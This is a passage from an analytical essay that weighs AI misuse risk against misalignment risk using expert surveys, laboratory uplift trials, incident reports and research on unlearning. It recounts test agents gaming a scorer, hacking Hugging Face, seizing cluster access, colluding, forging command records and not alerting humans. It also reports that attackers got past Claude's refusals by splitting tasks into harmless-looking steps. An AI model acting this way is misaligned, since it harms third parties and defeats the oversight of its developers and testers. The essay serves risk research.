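| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
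| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations reduce the figure for misalignment by 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent, so the business-as-usual figure is 17 per cent.

Weapons and cyberattacks is the closest of the 24 categories to severe misuse. It covers people who use AI to write malware, develop weapons or cause mass harm. If we divide its probability by the one for misalignment, we get

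Business as usual: 21.0 / 17 ≈ 1.24

Pragmatic mitigations: 12 / 9 ≈ 1.33

On these figures, a misuse catastrophe is somewhat more likely than a misalignment catastrophe in both scenarios. The apparent rise in the ratio from 1.24 to 1.33 means little, because the second ratio is based on rounded figures and could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.5.

In the experts' estimates, mitigations removed 43 per cent of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks and 47 per cent of the risk from misalignment. This is some, though not strong, evidence against Stein-Perlman's view that misuse is a much easier problem than misalignment. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined better chatbot safeguards and another a new international agency.

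Power centralisation and competitive dynamics, the two categories closest to the structural risks discussed earlier, scored about the same as misalignment under business as usual. But Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so some of its 16.6 per cent is probably misalignment risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that competition between companies and market concentration may need competition policy and labour protections as well as technical work.

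### Why the Delphi ratio is so uncertain

The largest problem is the category at the top of the table, dangerous capabilities, which includes deception, weapons design, hacking and self-replication. Saeri and colleagues explain that these could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, and that an AI system that helped make a bioweapon could plausibly belong both here and under weapons. If we assigned the whole category to misuse, the ratio would be (21.0 + 21.5) / 17 = 2.5. If we assigned it all to misalignment, it would be 21.0 / (17 + 21.5) = 0.55. Simple addition exaggerates both results because the categories overlap, but how we assign this one category is enough to change which risk is larger.

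The weapons category also differs from misuse as defined here. It includes autonomous weapons that a state builds and uses as their developer intended, which is not misuse, but excludes fraud and large-scale disinformation, which had their own categories. We can't correct for this by adding the estimates for those categories, because one event could count in several of them and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

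The financial threshold for a catastrophe also makes the estimates hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after pilot testers objected that existing damage already exceeded the lower figure. One expert still wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceeded the catastrophic level, which they put at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years. Someone who adds up the losses from thousands of ordinary crimes in this way will think a catastrophe almost certain, while someone who imagines a single devastating attack may think it unlikely. The average of 21 per cent combines both readings, so a funder worried about engineered pandemics should not treat it as the chance of one.

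AI may not be responsible for all of that 21 per cent. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post about the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk, not just AI. He suggested that if the answer was "not much", AI might simply have become associated with risks it had not increased. This matters more for misuse than for misalignment, because people can hack hospitals and make weapons without AI, while misalignment requires an AI system. If, for example, 10 of the 21 points would remain without AI, then AI would add only 11 points, and the ratio would fall to 11 / 17, or about 0.65.

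Experts estimated probabilities only for risks in their own fields, so the two estimates in the ratio come from different, though overlapping, groups. Each group may be unusually worried about the risk it studies. However, Saeri and colleagues also let every expert choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns, whatever their field. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, and misalignment was not among the top five. The higher estimate for weapons is therefore probably not due only to who rated it, although a vivid danger can attract votes without being more likely.

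The samples were also too small to establish which risk experts rated higher. The 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. Even if the misalignment figure were exactly 17 per cent, the ratio could be between 0.9 and 1.6, and uncertainty about misalignment would widen that range. The interval covers only how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, and does not account for the possibility that such experts are wrong.

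The surveyed experts may well be wrong about the absolute level of risk. They gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with mitigations, and they rated environmental harm as highly as weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues recognise that experts in a field often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. They also suspect that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk are more worried than those who don't.

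If experts overstated both risks by the same factor, the ratio between them would not change. But an expert who has to divide 100 points among five levels may put a few points on the highest level almost out of habit, and adding the same number of points to both risks makes them look more alike than they are. If that habit added 5 points to each risk, the underlying figures with mitigations would be 7 and 4 per cent, and the ratio would be 1.75 instead of 1.33.

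With errors this large in both directions, the study gives little reason to think either risk is several times as likely as the other to cause a catastrophe of this size by 2030. It is much less informative about how bad those catastrophes would be.

### What happens when the threshold rises

The calculations so far compare probabilities, but the misuse-to-misalignment ratio compares expected harm. The two comparisons give the same ratio only if misuse and misalignment catastrophes would be equally bad on average. The highest severity level in the Delphi study covers everything from a million deaths to human extinction, so the averages could differ widely. If the average misalignment catastrophe did ten times as much harm as the average misuse catastrophe, the ratio under business as usual would fall from 1.24 to 0.12.

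The study's average severity scores don't solve this problem, because the steps on its scale from 1 to 5 are very unequal. Weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49. Level 3 covers up to 99 deaths and level 4 up to a million, so shifting a few percentage points of probability between levels can change expected deaths enormously while barely changing the score.

For someone who cares only about irreversible catastrophes, misuse's lead over misalignment could easily reverse. The two risks would count equally if a misalignment catastrophe were just 1.24 times as likely as a misuse catastrophe to be irreversible. In the earlier example of the severity argument, 1 in 100 misuse catastrophes and 1 in 2 AI takeovers were assumed to be irreversible. One in 2 would be far too high for misalignment catastrophes here, because they also include cases like a misaligned system losing $100 billion on the stock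 market. But even if only 1 in 20 were irreversible, the ratio of misuse risk to misalignment risk would be 1.24 × 0.01 / 0.05, or about 0.25. Counting permanent dictatorships as misuse could raise it again.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some evidence of how estimates of different dangers depend on the threshold used. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated global risks and tried to persuade one another. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9 per cent and the chance of extinction at 1 per cent. The median expert gave 20 and 6 per cent.

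The superforecasters' median estimate was 1.8 per cent for a biological catastrophe, including natural pandemics, and about 0.01 per cent for biological extinction. The extinction estimate was therefore less than a hundredth of the catastrophe estimate for biological risk, compared with about a ninth for total risk. The experts' estimate for AI fell much less, from 12 per cent for catastrophe to roughly 3 per cent for extinction. These figures come from different groups, so they do not give a ratio, but they suggest that forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a pandemic to leave no survivors.

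In a separate survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.8 per cent chance that engineered pathogens would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, the lower of the two thresholds. Their figure for AI was 2.13 per cent, so the ratio of pathogen risk to AI risk is roughly 0.38. This is an imperfect substitute for the misuse-to-misalignment ratio because the pathogens could come from people who had no help from AI, the calculation leaves out cyberattacks, and the AI figure does not separate misuse from misalignment. The forecasts also date from before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer people would have expected a chatbot to help with laboratory work.

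*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) found that months of debate brought experts and superforecasters hardly any closer together, and that they disagreed most about AI. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12 per cent, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure. Dividing the same 0.8 per cent for engineered pathogens by the experts' 12 per cent gives a ratio of only 0.07.

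### A survey that divided existential risk

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked a question more relevant to ranking research agendas. In August 2020 they invited 135 AI safety and governance researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of six explanations was. Seventy-five replied. Three of the explanations were forms of misalignment: a single hostile system that quickly takes over, many systems that learn to seek influence, and systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The other three were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

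On average, respondents gave about 49 per cent to the three misalignment explanations together, 26 per cent to war and misuse together, and 25 per cent to "other". If misuse made up half of the 26 per cent, the ratio of misuse to misalignment was 13 / 49, or about 0.27. The ratio would be 0.78 if the "other" answers were all misuse, and 0.18 if they were all misalignment. At least a few respondents who chose "other" described variations on the misalignment explanations, so the true ratio is probably not near the top of that range.

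Misalignment led partly because it accounted for three of the five named scenarios. The median estimate for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, so respondents thought misuse about as likely as any single misalignment scenario. Had Clarke, Carlier and Schuett divided misuse into terrorism, coups and cyberwar, and combined all the takeover scenarios into one, respondents might have given misuse more. The scenario about easily measured goals also overlaps with structural risk, since it depends on many organisations adopting such systems under competitive pressure. Excluding it from misalignment raises the ratio of misuse to misalignment to about 0.4.

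The averages hide wide disagreement among respondents. For every explanation, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and 89 per cent of respondents gave at least two explanations 10 per cent or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. A funder who uses the average ratio is therefore relying on a figure that few of these researchers would have given.

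Many respondents also worked at organisations founded because of worries about AI takeover, which may have pushed the ratio down, much as the recruitment of specialists may have affected the Delphi study. Since entering the field, however, 69 per cent had become less confident in the story of a single system that quickly takes over. This does not necessarily mean they were less worried about misalignment, because some may have moved to one of the slower stories.

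Language models give a more extreme answer. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and which of four causes would be the main one. At default settings, 88 per cent of answers named rogue AI, 10 per cent an AI race, and almost none malicious use.

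The models' answers don't show that the ratio of misuse risk to misalignment risk is close to zero, because a model that put rogue AI at 51 per cent and malicious use at 49 per cent would give rogue AI as its answer every time. Kauk also thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts, so they do little to confirm what the experts said.

### What happens when the period lengthens

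Each estimate with a higher threshold also covers a longer period:

| Estimate | Threshold | Period | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | A million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | 2025–2030 | 1.2 |
| Saeri and colleagues, pragmatic mitigations | The same | 2025–2030 | 1.3 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Death of a tenth of humanity | To 2100 | 0.4 |
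| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Existential catastrophe | No end date | 0.3 |

The lower ratios further down the table could therefore come from the higher threshold, the longer period, or simply the choice of people and questions. The tournament makes it possible to look at the period by itself, because superforecasters estimated some risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100 at the same threshold. They did not do this for AI misuse, but they did for nuclear weapons, which also depend on human decisions and already exist:

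| By | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Nuclear divided by AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 0.50% | 0.01% | 50 |
| 2050 | 1.83% | 0.73% | 2.5 |
| 2100 | 4% | 2.13% | 1.9 |

The forecasters expected nuclear risk to build up fairly steadily from the start, but nearly all the AI risk to come after 2030. On their figures, nuclear weapons were fifty times as dangerous as AI up to 2030, but only about twice as dangerous over the century. The experts were more worried about AI but expected a similar delay. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.35 per cent by 2030 and 12 per cent by 2100, so only about 3 per cent of the century's risk came by 2030.

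Misuse of existing models should behave rather like nuclear risk, because criminals don't need to wait for a more capable system. In an overview of misuse by people, as opposed to takeover by AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk regards bioweapons and cyberattacks as uniquely concerning in the near term, citing AI's strength in software, the damage these weapons could do, and the falling barriers to getting them. A misaligned AI takeover would require abilities that today's systems may lack. If misuse risk stayed constant each year while misalignment risk grew, the ratio of misuse risk to misalignment risk would always be lower over a longer period.

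Misuse risk may not stay constant, though. Better models could give terrorists more uplift, meaning ability to do harm beyond what other available tools provide, and could make an AI-assisted coup possible. Misuse risk would then grow along with misalignment risk, and the ratio of misuse to misalignment risk might change little. The ratio could even rise if developers solved alignment but could not control who used their systems. Better defences, such as effective screening of DNA orders, would lower it.

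If AI progresses faster than forecasters expected in 2022, some of the misalignment risk they placed after 2030 would move into the next few years, lowering the ratio of misuse to misalignment risk over that period. That may partly explain why the Delphi panel put misuse only slightly ahead within five years, whereas the tournament's superforecasters saw hardly any risk from AI before 2030. But the Delphi panel also used a far lower threshold, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure how much expectations changed.

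A funder choosing research needs to know the ratio of misuse risk to misalignment risk for the years when the results will be in use. If a funder pays for three years' work on a training method, starting in late 2026, and companies then use the method for ten years, the relevant period is roughly 2029 to 2039. The Delphi study's forecasts cover less than a year of that period.

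## What trials and incidents show about each risk

Trials and incidents can show how much existing models help people who want to do harm, and what the models do when nobody has asked for harm. The surveyed experts had to guess at both. Much of this evidence is newer than the Delphi panel's answers from autumn 2025. No event described here came near the surveys' thresholds for a catastrophe, so each is evidence about a step towards one.

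### Novices in a laboratory

Until recently, research on biological uplift mostly tested what people could write down. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic, had run an uplift trial with human participants. Anthropic's trial gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. But someone who can write a good plan may still lack the lab skills to carry it out, such as keeping cells alive in a dish.

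*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants got no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed.

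The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the comparison is weak evidence of the models' effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them.

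Partial progress is more informative. Among people with language models, 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

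Suppose a funder had assumed that a model would triple a novice's chance of success, which means adding twice the unaided chance. At the trial's central estimate, the model adds only about 0.4 times the unaided chance, a fifth of what the funder assumed. At the top of the range, it adds 1.6 times the unaided chance, or four fifths of what the funder assumed. The trial is fairly good evidence against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out an increase that would matter if many people tried.

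The trial is weaker evidence about later models. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, which better models may do less often. The trial also tested people working alone for two months, and a trained biologist or a well-funded group might get more or less out of the same model. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over time, people with the models lost some confidence in them, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

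Anthropic's own assessments of newer models are more worrying. The company treats Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. In June it had judged that the preceding model, Mythos 5, fell short of its next threshold, which concerns novel weapons. But it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

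Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Such safeguards can put off paying customers, so Anthropic's use of them suggests that it takes the danger seriously. But assessing what a model could help with doesn't measure what people achieve with it. Language models had already beaten experts on some biology tests before Hong and colleagues' trial, yet novices who used them in the trial still mostly failed.

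### An espionage campaign

The evidence on cybersecurity includes a real attack. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by dividing the operation into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to work for a legitimate security firm.

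The campaign was misuse, since the attackers wanted harm and the developer did not. But a state's hackers could probably have broken into some of the targeted organisations without AI, so using it mainly saved them labour. Claude also sometimes overstated its findings, so people had to check them. The campaign should therefore raise estimates of how many attacks people will attempt more than estimates of how bad the worst one could be.

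The account is Anthropic's own, and a developer can monitor only the people who use its servers. If another group did the same with an open-weight model, no developer would have been able to report it, so the number of known cases is a minimum.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious misalignment incident began during a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It used the ExploitGym benchmark, in which an AI agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. It did not apply all the safeguards it uses in its public products.

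Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. During the incident, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained limited private data. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset.

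Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice anything until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

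The agents had already worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected the automated scorer to also check whether they had used the specified flaw. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR judged this to be the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their calculated answers.

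METR's investigators had good access but limited time. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI models, which often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

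### A second case, with another company's model

A similar incident happened within two weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs (about 8 per cent) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off.

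The AI Security Institute said the attempts were unsuccessful and caused no real-world harm that it knew of (quoted in Willison 2026, *Incident Report*). They took place between 25 and 28 July, and the institute contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* adds that neither model was on sale in the form tested, and that the institute wanted people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

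The institute's incident did much less harm than the Hugging Face attack, but it involved a different tester and, mostly, a different developer's model, so it is harder to blame the Hugging Face attack on some peculiarity of OpenAI's training. It also complicates Anthropic's assurances. On 24 July, the day before the incident began, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated its assessment that Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with different safeguards, posed "very low alignment risk". The rating could still be right about catastrophes, since none of the agents' attempts succeeded, but a low rating does not mean that a model will stay within its instructions when someone asks it to hack.

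### Hostile goals or too much zeal

Most commentators thought the agents were trying too hard to complete a task. The AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that he saw no sign of scheming in the Hugging Face attack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the behaviour was "rogue" in the sense of going far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not of a model developing malicious goals of its own. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls conduct like that in the institute's tests "genie behavior".

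The agents' restraint supports this view, since a group hostile to people would seem to have little reason to hold back. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". When one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. A few agents refused to join the attack.

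But several of METR's findings, which came out after some of these comments, do not fit the explanation that the agents were simply overzealous. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 already active on the message board joined in. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR searched the transcripts and found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

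Some agents also risked their own tasks to help the others, running experiments that could ruin their own attempt because the results might be useful to the rest. An agent pursuing only its own assignment would have had no reason to do this. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This looks like a modest version of instrumental convergence.

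Deception is harder to judge. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The forgeries METR found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. A human investigator would have read the same records, though, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also stressed deception in the institute's case, but neither incident is good evidence of scheming.

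Both cases still count as misalignment. Under Google DeepMind's definition, behavior is misaligned if the system knowingly acted against its developer's intent, with or without malice. The usual argument for AI takeover does not require malice either. The imaginary theorem-prover seized the world's computers without being hostile to people, and a much more capable system that pursued only a high score might take permanent control of whoever did the scoring as the safest way to get one.

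Such a system would probably give more warning than a schemer. The agents at Hugging Face made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI has begun training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. If this training works, the incident will have lowered the risk. But if it mainly removes the behaviour that developers can see, the next group of agents may hide what they do better.

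The tests also provide limited evidence about products on sale because they were run under different conditions. OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software used with its public ChatGPT models, and found that attacks on infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer. It also calculated that its existing monitors, which it had not switched on for this test, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These figures are more reassuring about ordinary customers' use of the models than about the period before release, when a company may be running its most capable model with the fewest safeguards.

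### Promises, tools and structural harm

Trials and incidents provide the least evidence about structural risk, because harm that builds up slowly across many organisations does not produce an incident with a date. The best evidence concerns racing between AI developers. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It replaced that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new one Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

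This is close to what the model of two racing companies predicts. Anthropic explicitly made the pause depend on competition, so its motives require less guessing than those in most of the cases the Midas Project collected. But the weaker promise is not itself a harm, and the new policy also committed the company to publishing reports on the risks of its models.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is evidence to the contrary. The company paused one kind of training for models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. It says the response came at significant cost and delayed its research. A company in a race can evidently pause some training for a few weeks after a public failure, but it is much less clear whether it would do so for a year, or before anything had gone wrong.

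AI agents might cause some structural harms by acting in large numbers, for example by withdrawing money from banks at the same time. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026) says that the structural risks of agents are "mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". It examines 177,436 publicly listed tools that agents can use to read data, analyse it or act on the world. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that act on the world rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use. The share of new tool packages built with AI help rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026.

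Stein's remark about structural risks comes from his review of earlier work rather than from these data. The data track tools and their downloads, so they would not show a bank run or job losses. They do suggest that the conditions for structural harm are growing, since tools for financial transactions were spreading fast. But software tools made up 90 per cent of downloads, so agents were still doing relatively little elsewhere in the economy. The absence of harm by February 2026 is therefore some evidence against a sudden crisis caused by the agents of that time, but hardly any against gradual disempowerment, which would not be expected to show so early.

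The Hugging Face attack is better counted as misalignment than as the first structural harm from agents, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI, which could have prevented the attack by itself with better isolation and monitoring. It did resemble structural harm in that it depended on hundreds of agents interacting. Removing any one of them would probably not have prevented it, since agents had set up another message board five hours before the main one. The attack hints at what could happen if the agents belonged to hundreds of companies, none of which could switch off the rest.

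### How far to move the ratio

A funder could start with the misuse-to-misalignment ratios from the surveys, which were about 1.2 for catastrophes within five years and 0.3 for existential catastrophes. The July incidents should lower them, but by how much depends on what the funder already believed. Suppose she gave a 10 per cent chance to a pessimistic view, on which expected harm from misalignment is 10, and a 90 per cent chance to an optimistic view, on which it is 1. Her estimate before July would have been

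0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

Suppose also that she thinks incidents like these were three times as likely if the pessimistic view is right. The odds on that view then rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25 per cent, and her estimate becomes

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.25

or about 1.7 times what it was. A funder who had started at 50 per cent would move from 5.5 to 7.75, an increase of only 1.4 times.

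The factor of three is a judgement. It should be above 1 because an optimist would have expected more of the agents to refuse, or at least one to tell somebody. But even an optimist could have expected some cheating from capable models given impossible hacking tasks and few safeguards, so the factor should not be enormous.

The same incidents are also evidence of higher misuse risk. If agents could break into a company without being told to, a criminal who got such a model to obey him could presumably use it to attack a hospital. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If this evidence and the espionage campaign raised the first funder's estimate of misuse risk by a fifth, both ratios would be multiplied by 1.2 / 1.7, or about 0.7. The five-year ratio would fall from 1.2 to about 0.85, and the existential one from 0.3 to about 0.2.

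The laboratory trial lowers the estimate of misuse. If attacks by novices with biological weapons made up a quarter of the funder's misuse estimate, and she cut that quarter by four fifths, the whole estimate would fall by a fifth, roughly cancelling the increase from cyberattacks. That cut would be reasonable for the models of 2025. The trial should count for much less when she assesses research that people will use between 2029 and 2039, because the models it tested will be several years out of date. Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful to her than another survey.

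The structural evidence is not a direct input to this ratio. Anthropic's changed commitment is a reason to expect somewhat more racing, but more racing would change the ratio only if it increased one risk more than the other. The tool data give her little reason to change her estimate of gradual disempowerment.

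## Unlearning and the removal of dangerous knowledge

A funder can use surveys, trials and incidents to estimate how large each risk is, but she also needs to know how much each agenda would reduce it. Unlearning is appealing because a model that does not know how to make a weapon cannot explain it to anyone, however cleverly they ask. But it is hard to tell whether a model has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it.

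### The training objective

Researchers start with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge they want to remove, such as papers on dangerous viruses. The retain set contains ordinary text that the model should handle as well as before. They then train the model to minimise a combined loss, a number that measures how far it is from what they want:

L = L(forget) + α × L(retain)

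L(forget) falls as the model loses its knowledge of the forget set. L(retain) rises if the model changes on the retain set, and α sets how heavily the researchers penalise such changes.

The simplest way to make a model forget is to run ordinary training backwards, so that it gets worse at predicting the forget set. Barez and colleagues report that this tends to damage unrelated abilities too. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed RMU, a more targeted method that works on the model's internal activity. They told a model that it was a novice at bioterrorism, then that it was an expert, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Training pushed the model's activity on biology papers in the novice direction and penalised any change in its activity on Wikipedia articles.

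To measure the results, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An early version had 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the released one. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the dangerous details, because publishing those would help attackers. These are the scores of two open-weight models before and after unlearning. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on the first three tests.

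| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge | Conversation score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. One of them had lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 59.5 per cent while cutting its conversation score to 1. The new method was still imprecise. It left knowledge of general biology and computer science mostly intact but removed much of the introductory virology and computer security that students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to remove knowledge of chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

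They also attacked the unlearned Yi model with an automated jailbreak. The attack had extracted answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. They tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, so the result is encouraging but thin evidence. The test also covered only what an attacker can do by changing the prompt.

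### Whether the knowledge stays removed

Someone who has a model's weights can train it further. Barez and colleagues report that a model can quickly relearn hazardous knowledge it had unlearned, sometimes even from a small amount of harmless, unrelated training.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and ask about the others. If the model had lost the others, the retraining could not have taught them. In evaluations the paper cites, leading unlearning methods had recovery rates above 88 per cent, which suggests that most of the knowledge was never removed.

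In the latest results, retraining can still largely reverse unlearning, but a new method limits the recovery. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested Zephyr-7B on the biology part of WMDP. After a standard unlearning method, the model answered about 26 per cent of questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers retrained it on a few dozen examples of the forgotten material, it reached 63 per cent, close to the 65.5 per cent that Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning. With the paper's own method added, the retrained model reached only 36 per cent.

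That is a substantial gain against this attack, but an attacker can choose a different one. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, including some said to resist retraining. Some slowed relearning under certain conditions, but none prevented it once the researchers had tried enough training settings. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from earlier work, that unlearning is about as easy to undo as refusal training because both mainly hide the model's knowledge.

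Applying unlearning to a finished model can make dangerous knowledge harder to get by asking, but it has so far given little protection against a determined person who can retrain the model.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

Developers can avoid this problem by filtering the dangerous material out of the text used in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model acquires most of its knowledge. Data filtering isn't strictly unlearning, because the model never learns the material.

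*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), reports the most thorough test with biological knowledge (this O'Brien is not the first author of the expert survey). The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered text. They screened documents against a list of suspicious terms, and more than 90 per cent passed without further checks. In the strictest version, they dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms. In a gentler version, a small classifier reviewed some of these documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

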